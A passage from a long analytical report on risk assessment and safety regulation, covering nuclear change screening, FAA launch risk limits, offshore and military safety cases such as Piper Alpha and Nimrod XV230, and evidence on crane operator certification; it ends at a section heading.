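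*NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), a report by the NRC's inspector general, examined the agency's oversight of the replacement. A former senior NRC official told investigators that the company should have applied for an amendment. According to Utility Dive, the official thought that the NRC's review of an application might have uncovered the flaw. Nobody can know whether it would have. But an assessor who does not foresee the vibration can honestly answer "no" to all eight questions, so the screening catches only dangers that the company already recognises.

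### One launch licence, new calculations

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates commercial rocket launches in the United States under Part 450 of its rules. The eCFR's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020) allows one licence to cover many launches of the same vehicle or family of vehicles for up to five years. However, the eCFR's *Safety Requirements* allows a company to begin each flight only if "all risks to the public" meet the risk limits.

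The main limit is on collective risk, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure if the company could repeat it many times. It must not exceed 0.0001, or one casualty per 10,000 launches. This figure excludes people in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites, who have separate limits. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. The chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft must also stay below one in a million.

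Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 100 chance of failing while it passes near a coast, and the debris from such a failure would injure 0.005 people on average. The collective risk from that part of the flight is:

1/100 × 0.005 = 0.00005

That is half the limit. If the next customer's satellite needs a different path, with three times as many people under the possible debris, the result is 0.00015 and the launch cannot go ahead as planned, even though the rocket and the licence are the same.

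The FAA approves the company's methods when it grants the licence, and the company reruns the calculations for a new mission with new inputs. These include the path, the payload, the chance of failure given earlier flights, where people will be, and the weather in which the rocket may fly. The company uses them to work out where debris could land, how far away a blast could break windows, and whether toxic gas could reach anyone. It normally sends the updated results to the FAA at least 30 days before the flight. A company can skip the update if it showed in its application that the results do not depend on the mission, because the original assessment then covers later missions within the same limits.

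The results determine the flight hazard areas, which are the regions of land, sea or air that must be surveyed, publicised, controlled or evacuated. If a launch fails the test, the company can change the flight path, clear a larger area or wait for different winds.

Because the collective limit applies to average harm, a very reliable rocket might pass it even though one badly timed failure would hurt many people. Part 450 therefore has separate requirements on high-consequence events, which the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) explains. In general, the company estimates the harm assuming the rocket has already failed, and it may need a system for ending the flight safely. The risk criteria remain open to argument, and the FAA's *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report* includes an industry committee's proposal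 to review them.

### When a separate assessment is worth writing

Assessing each operation separately takes time and takes skilled people away from other work. It is worth doing if conditions vary enough between operations to change the risk, the worst outcome is severe, and the findings can still change the plan.

Rocket launches meet all these conditions. So does blasting, where each blast goes into different rock and nobody can undo it. A nuclear plant's worst outcome is severe, but its conditions hardly vary between ordinary days, so it makes more sense to assess changes than each day's operation. Conditions may vary a good deal for a small drone flying over a closed field, but nobody outside the crew is in danger, so a standard scenario is enough.

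The easiest condition to overlook is that the result must be able to change the plan. If the assessor starts work after the company has hired the rig, bought the equipment and promised a date, acting on any problem they find will be expensive. This is an argument for SORA's two-phase process, in which the company settles the scores and requirements, ideally with the authority's agreement, before it collects the full evidence. If the assurance level turns out too high, the company can still redesign the operation cheaply.

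### A thousand identical flights

Suppose the inspection company flies the same half-hour farmland route 1,000 times, for a total of 500 flight hours. At SORA's target rate, the expected number of deaths on the ground is below 0.0005 for the whole series. Writing the assessment 1,000 times would not reduce that number, and assessors who copy the same page every day will probably stop reading it.

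Under a generic location authorisation from the CAA, a company can fly a drone at many places if the pilot keeps it in sight and the company has shown that it can identify suitable areas and buffers itself. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, the CAA approves the specific areas, and the company may not choose new ones on its own. The company's freedom to choose locations depends on how much harm a wrong choice could do and how easily the pilot would notice the mistake.

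Each flight still needs a check against the limits, because conditions can change between otherwise identical flights, such as when a farmer holds a festival next to the route. The CAA requires a procedure for finding out whether a crowd above the permitted size has gathered within a kilometre. This check takes minutes and catches the kind of change that would make the old assessment wrong.

Repeated flights also provide evidence about risk. If the company completes 1,000 comparable flights without losing control, it can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of losing control is below about 3 in 1,000 per flight. That is useful, but far from enough to confirm a target of one death per million hours. An error in a generic assessment, such as misjudging the strength of the parachute, affects every flight, so a generic assessment deserves a more careful review than one written for a single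 flight.

Limiting the risk from each operation does not limit the total risk. A person living near a launch site could face a one-in-a-million risk from each launch. With 100 launches a year, their annual risk would be 1 in 10,000, even though every launch met the limit.

### Small changes that add up

Nuclear regulators have worked on this problem for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced the "more than minimal" test in 1999 (Federal Register, 1999). Its staff proposed to treat an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit, with a lower guideline value as a further cap. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety replied that nobody had properly justified the 10 per cent figure, and asked for more explanation of how to manage successive increases.

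If a company makes ten "minimal" changes and each uses a tenth of the remaining margin, together they use about 65 per cent of the original margin (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), unless the lower cap stops them sooner.

As a safeguard, the rule requires the company to count its earlier changes as part of the baseline, so it cannot assess a new pump as though it had never fitted last year's weaker motor. This catches changes that interact, but it also means the company measures each new increase in risk from a level that earlier increases have already raised.

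In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting companies answer the questions with probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how likely different combinations of failures are to damage the reactor. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a single change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly chance of core damage, and the total chance would have to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material would be ten times stricter.

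A plant whose yearly chance of core damage is 1 in 20,000 could make about 100 changes, each just under the limit for a single change, before its risk doubled to the total limit of 1 in 10,000. Each change would pass alone, so the total limit is needed to stop the process. That limit works only if the company's risk model is accurate and includes every change. The committee raised questions about the quality and uncertainty of these models, but it supported the proposal overall and pointed to decades of experience with them.

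The proposal would also let companies with an approved checking programme change some methods of analysis without asking the NRC first (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). In July the NRC's chairman told Power Magazine that the commission hoped to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

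Offshore law instead requires a thorough review of the whole safety case at least every five years. This can uncover accumulated changes that a running total would miss because nobody recorded them as risky, but the company may rely on an out-of-date safety case for years between reviews. Using a running total and periodic reviews together would cover more than either alone.

### Two safe operations that are dangerous together

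Each of the two permits for pump A on Piper Alpha described a reasonable job, but the jobs were dangerous in combination. Similarly, two containers of fissile material can be harmless apart but start a chain reaction side by side. Assessing each job more carefully will not reveal such a danger unless the assessor knows about the other job.

SORA covers collisions between drones and crewed aircraft, but EASA has left collisions between two drones to a later revision. Under SORA, companies that fly many drones at once are expected to keep their own aircraft apart. Two companies could therefore each hold a valid authorisation for the same valley even though neither assessment covers the other's drones. The CAA may require a separate application for multiple simultaneous operations.

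Part 450 deals with some of the overlap by setting a risk limit for workers at neighbouring sites, so the launch company has to know who they are and where they will be. British offshore law does so by requiring companies to give notice of joint operations. Both rules work only if the companies recognise the overlap beforehand. On a shared site, the practical remedy is to give one person a current list of all the work under way and the authority to stop any of it.

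## Whether written assessments make operations safer

The regimes described so far all assume that writing an assessment makes the work safer. The usual argument for this has four premises:

- Hazards differ from case to case, so general rules miss some of them.
- Writing an assessment uncovers hazards that people have stopped noticing.
- People change the equipment or the way they work because of the assessment.
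- Someone outside the company can read the assessment and challenge it.

A written assessment makes operations safer only if the company finds the hazard and then acts on it. An outside check matters because companies have reasons to skimp on both steps.

### Different hazards, copied text

Drilling companies doubted from the start that every installation needed its own safety case. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Drilling managers said the law was a response to a fire on a large production platform and had little to do with rigs. One manager complained about having to write separate safety cases for installations of identical design.

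This objection has some force, since a generic assessment can cover identical equipment. But two rigs that are identical when they leave the shipyard will age differently, and their owners will repair and modify them differently. Production platforms vary more. Even those that look alike usually differ in design and equipment, according to Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea installations for HSE from 1991 to 2001. He made this point in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to a critic of safety cases.

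A bigger problem is that companies may use the same text for different hazards. Oil companies had to have plans for responding to spills in the Gulf of Mexico, and the regulator had approved BP's plan before the Macondo blowout in 2010. The presidential commission on the disaster found that BP had copied several pages about wildlife from government websites without checking that they applied to the Gulf. The plan therefore covered sea lions, sea otters and walruses, none of which live there. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, members pointed out that four other large oil companies had nearly identical plans, three of which also mentioned walruses.

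Companies that drill in the same waters threaten the same animals, so they could sensibly share an accurate list of them. But the list for the Gulf included walruses, which do not live there, so nobody who knew the Gulf can have read it carefully, either at the companies or at the regulator. BP made a more serious error when it estimated that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well released far less than that a day, and skimming still recovered only about 3 per cent of the oil.

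### What writing can uncover

Many people who have written safety cases think they learned something from the work. One manager told the Aberdeen researchers that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before they wrote a safety case.

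These are opinions, often from people who had spent a lot of money on the exercise. The companies' risk calculations are somewhat better evidence. One platform in HSE's evaluation started production in 1993, so its designers probably knew about Piper Alpha and the coming law. Even so, its safety case included changes that the company expected to cut the yearly risk to each worker from 1.1 in 1,000 to 0.44 in 1,000.

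People who already believe a system is safe may not look very hard for hazards. The best-documented example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, and XV230 had been the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. The fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in one incident in a war zone since the Falklands War of 1982.

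The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In its summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a duct that carried hot air from the engines.

The manufacturers had created the danger in three stages, fitting the Nimrod's duct in about 1969, connecting a cooling unit to it in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s were a warning, but people got used to them. In November 2004 the duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

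In September 2002 new regulations required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, was the main assessor and did the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence, in the role of operating company, had a project team do the last phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, reviewed the work as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning that it had not finished dealing with them, and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct.

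At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately withheld how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed the work off without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated hazard H73 "Tolerable".

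In the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the Nimrod safety case had cost several hundred thousand pounds. The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had taken no part in the work, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

The people responsible were also under pressure to save money. Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a target to cut the defence logistics organisation's costs by 20 per cent within about five years. In 1998 an airworthiness team had warned that the Nimrod force was short of people and experience, and officials dismissed the warning as emotive. The project team's leader told the review that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a level of senior oversight. Haddon-Cave considered these pressures a significant cause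 of the accident but not an excuse.

In the Nimrod case, the assessors had listed the hot duct as a hazard (H73), but they failed to assess it properly, nobody acted on it, and the independent adviser did not notice. Haddon-Cave concluded that with "proper skill, care and attention" the safety case would have prevented the loss. That is a counterfactual judgement, but a plausible one, because the hazard was already listed as open.

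The finished document may also have done harm by giving the project team a "false sense of security". Without a safety case, the team would at least have known that nobody had done the analysis. Haddon-Cave thought most people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years.

### From safety cases to risk cases

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Many described an old aircraft as originally designed, without considering its age. Outside consultants wrote them, sometimes without having seen the aircraft, and auditors checked the process but not the substance.

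Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep safety cases, but to shorten them and write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that the writers would start from the risks and not from a presumption of safety. He proposed defining them as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". His six principles form the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

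A senior railway inspector had already made a similar complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, saying that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Employees who help to write a case know what is in it and how people actually do the work.

Writing a case in-house also has a weakness. The RAF's own people had lived with fuel leaks for decades and could have brought the same "safe anyway" assumption to the document. To address this, Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority to oversee military airworthiness.

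The ministry still uses the old name, "safety case", in *Regulatory Article 1205*, the current British rule for military aircraft. But the regulator's manual, the MAA's *MASSC*, has a chapter on the mistakes made with the Nimrod and other common traps.

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the idea of a safety case is itself the problem. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defined a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, so its writer knows the conclusion before starting. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The writer is therefore likely to overlook the evidence that matters most, and a regulator who follows the argument step by step may come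 to share the writer's view.

Leveson preferred rules that require a company to follow a particular process. In *NYTimes* (2014), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, she argued that such a process is not subject to confirmation bias because the company does not choose which information to give the regulator.

Wilkinson accepted that confirmation bias exists but argued that the regulator's job is to challenge the case, and that this is why Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on such challenge. In the same *NYTimes* thread, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias were such a big problem, the engineers whom American regulators authorise to check aircraft designs on their behalf did not suffer badly from it. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment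 to both civil aviation authorities and regulators who require safety cases, and saw no systematic bias among the assessors.

Ladkin's question assumes that civil aviation has no such problem, which is disputed. A better reply is that the results of a fixed process also depend on what the people following it expect to find, as the answers to the nuclear screening questions did at San Onofre.

Changing what the document has to show can meet much of Leveson's objection. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, told the Nimrod review that no system is absolutely safe. They thought a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and identify where more work is necessary. Kelly also warned that developing a case and criticising one take different skills, and that the critical skills are often missing. A company could have a separate person criticise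 the case by looking for accidents it leaves out.

The Nimrod accident does not settle whether safety cases make operations safer. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. Haddon-Cave, who wrote the report, blamed the Nimrod safety case and condemned a culture of "paper safety", but he also called safety cases "invaluable" when companies use them properly. The assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" came from 30 years of flying, not from the format of the document, and engineers who shared it could have hurried through a prescribed hazard analysis too.

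Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, also of York, reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that companies only ever produce them at the end of development, but they think the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Leveson identifies a real way for safety cases to fail, but does not establish that they fail more often than the alternatives.

### From the page to the platform

An assessment can be accurate and still have no effect on the work. Mike Baily, then at HSE, described this danger in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996). Onshore project teams had usually managed the writing of offshore safety cases, with much help from consultants who left once HSE accepted the document. Workers found it hard to connect the risk calculations with their daily jobs. Baily warned that offshore practice could easily drift from the accepted case. HSE inspectors had already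 used their legal powers to make a company pass on essential information about hazards.

The workers had mixed knowledge of safety cases. Of the 1,102 who answered a questionnaire for HSE's evaluation, almost one in four thought a safety case was an instruction from HSE to make improvements, and more than one in five thought HSE was responsible for writing it. Still, 72 per cent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks.

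Safety cases have not become easier to use since. In 2018, Thompson and Taylor described safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages. There were 17 regulations on safety cases in 1992 and 41 in 2015. Under the related rules, companies may have to include details of room temperature, windows and lavatories, which have little to do with explosions. Thompson and Taylor suggested keeping a full version for the regulator and giving the workforce a short one. Workers would find the short version easier to read, but the company would have to keep the two documents consistent.

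A safety case can make a platform safer before anyone there reads it. According to Baily, about 80 per cent of the £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion that the industry spent on implementing Cullen's recommendations went on hardware. A firewall protects workers whether or not they know why the company installed it. But other rules required some of the measures this money paid for, such as emergency shutdown valves, so not all the spending was due to safety cases. Procedures, however, depend on people knowing and following them every day, and a long document that nobody uses will do little to help with that.

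### What outsiders can check

By the end of March 1995, HSE's inspectors had raised 13 issues with the early safety cases that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept their cases, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. Companies responded by installing or modifying equipment, analysing hazards more rigorously, and protecting escape routes better against fire.

HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline of 30 November 1995. Baily reported that it accepted many only because the companies promised major improvements. The inspectors may have negotiated these improvements and so had no need to refuse any cases. Or perhaps no regulator would have shut down a large part of the North Sea oil industry, and the companies knew it. The 588 issues support the first explanation, but promised improvements are weaker evidence than completed ones,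 and in 1996 Baily still listed delivering them among the main challenges.

A reviewer can also check the wrong thing. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, a former railway inspector said that audits had "tended to chase paper trails". Auditors asked whether the company followed its safety case, but rarely asked whether the safety case was any good. QinetiQ did not even read the Nimrod reports. When a regulator has too few skilled reviewers, it has to choose between long delays and superficial checks.

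In 2005 HSE rewrote the offshore regulations, partly to move staff from assessing safety cases to inspecting installations. That shift fits the evidence fairly well. An inspector on the platform can check whether the fire pumps start and whether the crew know the escape routes, which an assessor cannot learn from reading the safety case.

### Measuring the effect

The most quoted figure in favour of safety cases is a 70 per cent fall in risk. It comes from HSE's 1995 evaluation, which compared the companies' own estimates of risk on 13 installations before and after the improvements in their safety cases.

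The method was simple. For each installation, HSE multiplied the yearly risk of death per person by the number of people exposed, which it took to be twice the number on board because crews take turns offshore. One steel platform dating from 1978 had 155 people on board and an estimated risk of 3.9 in 1,000. After the planned work, the risk would be 0.83 in 1,000. The expected deaths per year were therefore:

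Before: 155 × 2 × 0.0039 = 1.21

After: 155 × 2 × 0.00083 = 0.26

HSE predicted that expected deaths across all 13 installations would fall from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70 per cent, if companies completed the work. Baily later described this prediction as a reduction that had already happened.

Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. The same data imply a fall of a little over half on the other ten installations together. One small, normally uncrewed platform had the highest risk per person, and its estimate did not change. How much an installation could improve therefore depended heavily on how bad it was to begin with.

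The estimates came from the companies' staff and contractors, who needed HSE to accept their safety cases. HSE argued that many of the uncertainties would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is reasonable for an error that affects both figures equally, such as a wrong estimate of how often pipes leak. But if a company overestimates how well a new fire barrier will work, the error affects only the "after" figure and makes the improvement look too large.

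The evaluation also had no comparison group. Companies were responding to Piper Alpha, other new laws and commercial pressures, and some would have rebuilt their oldest platforms anyway. HSE acknowledged that the reduction was probably not due to the safety case regulations alone. The 13 installations covered about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, and HSE chose them because their safety cases contained enough numerical data, rather than for being representative.

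The evaluation shows that when companies had to write down their risks, they identified a lot of work that they expected to save lives. It cannot show how many lives that work saved, or how many the companies would have saved without the regulations.

The costs are easier to estimate. The Aberdeen researchers estimated that the safety case regulations alone led to £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion of spending up to the end of 1995. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents, but in 1995 companies could identify only small financial savings.

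### Why accident records do not settle it

Differences in accident rates between industries may not show whether safety cases work. Leveson wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support the claim. Even if the claim were true, offshore oil production could have more accidents than another industry because it is more dangerous, whatever the regulator requires.

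Counting minor injuries is a poor way to judge whether safety cases prevent disasters, because a company can have few slips and falls and still be close to an explosion. Counting disasters takes too long because they are rare. Suppose that a country has one major offshore disaster every 20 years on average, and that safety cases halve the rate. The chance of a 20-year period without a disaster would be about 37 per cent without safety cases and 61 per cent with them. Whether a disaster occurred in a given 20 years would therefore be only weak evidence of whether safety cases worked.

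*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* is a 2018 report by a committee of the US National Academies on how to choose between types of regulation. The committee distinguished prescriptive rules from goal-setting rules, and rules about single components from rules about the overall risk of an operation. It found that no type is best everywhere and that the right choice depends on the hazard and on the abilities of the companies and the regulator. It also recognised that a regulation's effect is difficult to measure when disasters are rare.

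Later British evidence consists largely of opinions. Officials reviewed the 2015 offshore regulations using surveys, workshops and interviews with companies, safety representatives and regulators. Most respondents saw no noticeable benefits from the minor changes the regulations had made. This provides little evidence about the value of safety cases, because every installation already had one by then. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed several industries and found criticism of safety cases as "tick-box" exercises, along with studies reporting a lack of evidence that they work as a tool for regulators.

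### Documents for single operations

The evidence above concerns documents for a whole installation or type of aircraft. It does not show that a permit, a job safety analysis or a well notification makes a particular job safer. An installation's safety case is most useful when it leads to a new firewall or a better escape route. A document for a single job usually comes too late for either, so it can only change how the crew does the work or stop the job.

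Piper Alpha shows that permits can fail, but not how often they work, because investigators rarely visit jobs where a permit prevented an accident.

In principle, documents for single operations are easier to study than safety cases, because the same kind of job happens thousands of times. In surgery, for example, a 2009 study covered eight hospitals in different countries that had introduced the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which the team goes through before, during and after each operation. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

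However, the researchers compared the same hospitals before and after the change, and other improvements may have contributed. A much larger study in 2014 covered 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, which had to report publicly on their use of checklists. The death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with, and some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist is meant to prompt.

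A checklist contains steps people already know are important, so these studies test whether a document for each operation changes behaviour. That seems to depend on how seriously people use it. The studies do not test whether writing a fresh assessment for each job uncovers hazards that a good generic assessment would miss.

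## What certification attests and whether it works

The quality of a risk assessment depends on the person who writes it, and it protects people only if the workers can follow it. A regulator can leave companies to choose capable people, as British law does with well examiners, or require an outside body to test them first. The United States requires outside tests for crane operators and for the people in charge of blasting at surface coal mines. Britain has promised them for fire risk assessors, after a public inquiry found that the assessor for Grenfell Tower had invented some of his qualifications.

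### Five terms and three people

Laws and official reports use the words for ability and permission loosely, so it helps to fix them with examples:

- Competence is a person's actual ability to do a task. An operator who can set up a certain crane on soft ground and lower its load safely is competent for that job, with or without a certificate.
- Qualification is the employer's own finding of competence. American construction companies must evaluate crane operators on the equipment they will use and record the result.
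- Certification is an outside body's finding. The National Commission for the Certification of Crane Operators (NCCCO) gives American operators a written and a practical test.
- A licence is a legal permission without which a person or organisation may not do the work. In Britain, only contractors with a licence from HSE may do the riskiest asbestos removal, as HCR Law's *New Law On Asbestos Management* (2026) explains.
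- Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is fit to certify, test or audit others. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits bodies that certify fire risk assessors. A consultation by the British housing ministry, MHCLG's *Fire risk assessors profession* (2026), counted only two of them.

A certificate shows that someone met a standard set by another body on a certain date. How well it predicts competence depends on the standard, the test and how long ago the person passed. Where the law requires a certificate to work, as it does for American crane operators, the certificate is in practice also a licence. Official documents sometimes use these terms differently. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry called for "mandatory accreditation" of fire risk assessors, by which it meant what this report calls certification.

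A regulator could require certificates from workers, assessors or reviewers, and an examiner would have to test each group for something different. A worker has to do a task well, and the examiner can watch them do it. An assessor has to foresee what could go wrong, but most of the hazards an assessor misses never cause an accident, so the mistakes stay hidden. A reviewer has to find faults in someone else's reasoning and report them to people who may not want to hear about them. The best evidence on whether certification works comes from crane operators, because there are many of them and deaths are officially recorded.

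### California's crane operators

California began requiring certificates for operators of mobile and tower cranes on 1 June 2005. The state's safety regulator later compared its accident records for the three years before and after that date, excluding cranes whose operators did not need a certificate. NCCCO (2008) published the counts.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Injury cases before | Injury cases after |
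|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with power lines | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Struck by a load | 4 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Crane overturned | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 30 | 13 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If the risk had stayed the same, the probability that two or fewer of the 12 deaths would have occurred in the later period is about 2 per cent. But the comparison does not include a state without the new rule or account for the hours that cranes worked. House building in California also fell steeply in the later period, which probably meant fewer lifts.

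The breakdown by type of accident fits less well with the idea that certification caused the fall. Operators prevent overturning mainly by setting the crane on firm ground and reading the load chart, a table of the heaviest loads the crane can lift in each position. Certification tests these skills, but overturning accidents did not decrease. The biggest drop was in accidents where a load struck someone, which also depend on the riggers who attach the load and the people who signal to the operator, and the 2005 requirement covered only operators. With numbers this small, the pattern could be due to chance, but it suggests that other things on building sites were changing too. The state engineer who presented the figures called them "a positive trend" and conceded that statistics may not give the full picture.

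### The federal rule and its delays

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, used to require only that crane operators be "qualified by training or experience", which left the judgement to employers. In 2003 it set up a committee to negotiate a new rule. The members came from crane manufacturers, construction companies, unions, insurers and an organisation that trained and tested operators and stood to gain from compulsory tests. The committee concluded that the general duty on employers was ineffective and that crane work would not become much safer unless accredited outside bodies tested operators.

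OSHA issued its crane rule in November 2010 and gave operators until November 2014 to get certified. The rule required certificates to state both the type of crane and its lifting capacity. OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018) reports that two accredited testing organisations certified people only by type. They argued that testing by capacity would cost a lot and would not improve safety.

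The other, more serious problem was that OSHA had meant certification to replace the employer's duty to check that operators were competent, so that duty would have ended when certificates became compulsory. This surprised many people in the industry, and some called it a step backwards for safety. OSHA postponed the deadline to November 2017 and then to November 2018 while it rewrote the rule.

### What employers do with a certificate

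Before rewriting its 2010 crane rule, OSHA held more than 40 site visits, calls and meetings with construction companies, crane rental firms, unions, insurers, testing bodies and others. None of the company representatives would let someone run one of their cranes on the basis of a certificate alone. Most had not realised that the 2010 rule would have allowed this.

The companies described similar ways of training new operators. A trainee starts in the classroom, practises in a storage yard, and then works on small cranes and simple lifts beside an experienced operator. Full qualification typically takes one to three years. Employers test experienced recruits on a crane, check their references and keep watching them as the jobs get harder. Most companies valued outside certificates as proof of basics such as reading load charts, inspecting the crane and recognising common hazards, but they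 thought less of the practical test because candidates took it without real loads or building-site conditions.

These companies had agreed to talk to their regulator, which careless employers are less likely to do, so the interviews are a better guide to what good companies do than to what most companies do. They are still evidence against making certification the only requirement, because these employers could have saved money by accepting a certificate without further checks, and they chose to check anyway.

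### Why the 2018 rule requires three things

The 2018 rule requires training, certification and an evaluation by the employer, because each can miss something that another may catch. Training teaches the skill, but trainers may not find out who has failed to learn it. Certification tests everyone against the same standard, through a body that is not under pressure to get the crane working. An operator can also take a certificate from an outside body to a new employer. But no standard test can reproduce every crane and site. OSHA compared the certificate to a driver's licence, which does not guarantee that its holder can drive every vehicle in all conditions. Many people who advised OSHA compared it instead to a learner's permit.

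The employer knows the crane, the ground and the lift, so it is best placed to judge whether an operator can do a particular job, but it also has a schedule to keep. Before 2010, when employers alone judged operators, the quality of their judgements varied widely, so the negotiating committee wanted outside tests.

OSHA estimated that evaluating operators, documenting the results and providing extra training would cost about $1.6 million a year for some 117,000 operators, or about $14 each. The figure is low because most employers already did these things. OSHA also dropped the requirement to certify by capacity, and expected this to save about $25.7 million once, plus about $400,000 a year. The extra detail had made certificates more expensive, and OSHA found no gain in safety from it.

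### Crane deaths since 1997

The longest study of the federal rule is *Certification in Crane Operations* by the National Safety Council, an American safety charity, which worked with NCCCO's foundation. The study covers official records of crane deaths in construction from 1997 to 2024, except for 2019 and 2022, for which records were not available.

Crane deaths in construction averaged 36 a year up to 2010 and 17.4 a year afterwards, a fall of 51 per cent. An interrupted time series analysis, which tests for changes beyond the existing trend, found no significant change in 2010, when the rule was introduced, or in 2018, when certification became compulsory. Deaths had already been falling by about 4 per cent a year, which by itself would make the average for the later 14 years about 43 per cent lower than for the earlier 14.

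The council argues that this does not show certification to be useless. NCCCO began certifying operators in 1996, and states, insurers and large contractors demanded certificates long before the federal government did, so any benefit would have arrived gradually and looked like part of the trend. That is possible, but better training, better cranes and stricter site rules would have produced the same gradual fall. Between 1997 and 2024, crane deaths per construction worker fell by 71 per cent, while the rate of all deaths at work fell by 26 per cent. Something specific to cranes therefore probably improved, but the effect of certification cannot be separated from the effects of other changes in these data.

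The study could also have missed a real effect of the rule. With about 17 deaths a year, chance alone would change the count by about four from one year to the next, enough to hide an improvement of 10 or even 20 per cent. Even a clear drop in 2010 would not have shown that certification was the cause, because the same rule tightened the requirements on ground conditions, assembly, inspection and power lines.

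Other studies the council summarises have mixed results. In Ontario, crane deaths fell by nearly 81 per cent over a study period from 1969 to 2002, after the province introduced compulsory training and licensing between 1979 and 1982. The fall may not be due to certification alone, because operators also had to train and many other causes could have contributed over three decades. An evaluation of the 2010 federal rule, published in 2016, found fewer crushing accidents and fewer people struck by loads, but no significant change in crane accidents overall. A systematic review in 2022 found little evidence that certification alone reduces injuries.

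The council also ran a survey, in which 91 per cent of respondents agreed that working with certified people makes a site safer. It invited about 42,500 certificate holders and advertised the survey more widely, but only 376 people responded. People who have paid for a certificate are likely to think well of it, which may have raised that figure of 91 per cent.

In the survey, 74 per cent of operators felt more confident about spotting hazards after certification and 73 per cent about load charts, but only 61 per cent about handling loads. Experienced operators gained less confidence than new ones. Employers similarly told OSHA that a certificate is most useful for checking that someone new to the job knows the basics.

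### The blaster who signs the design

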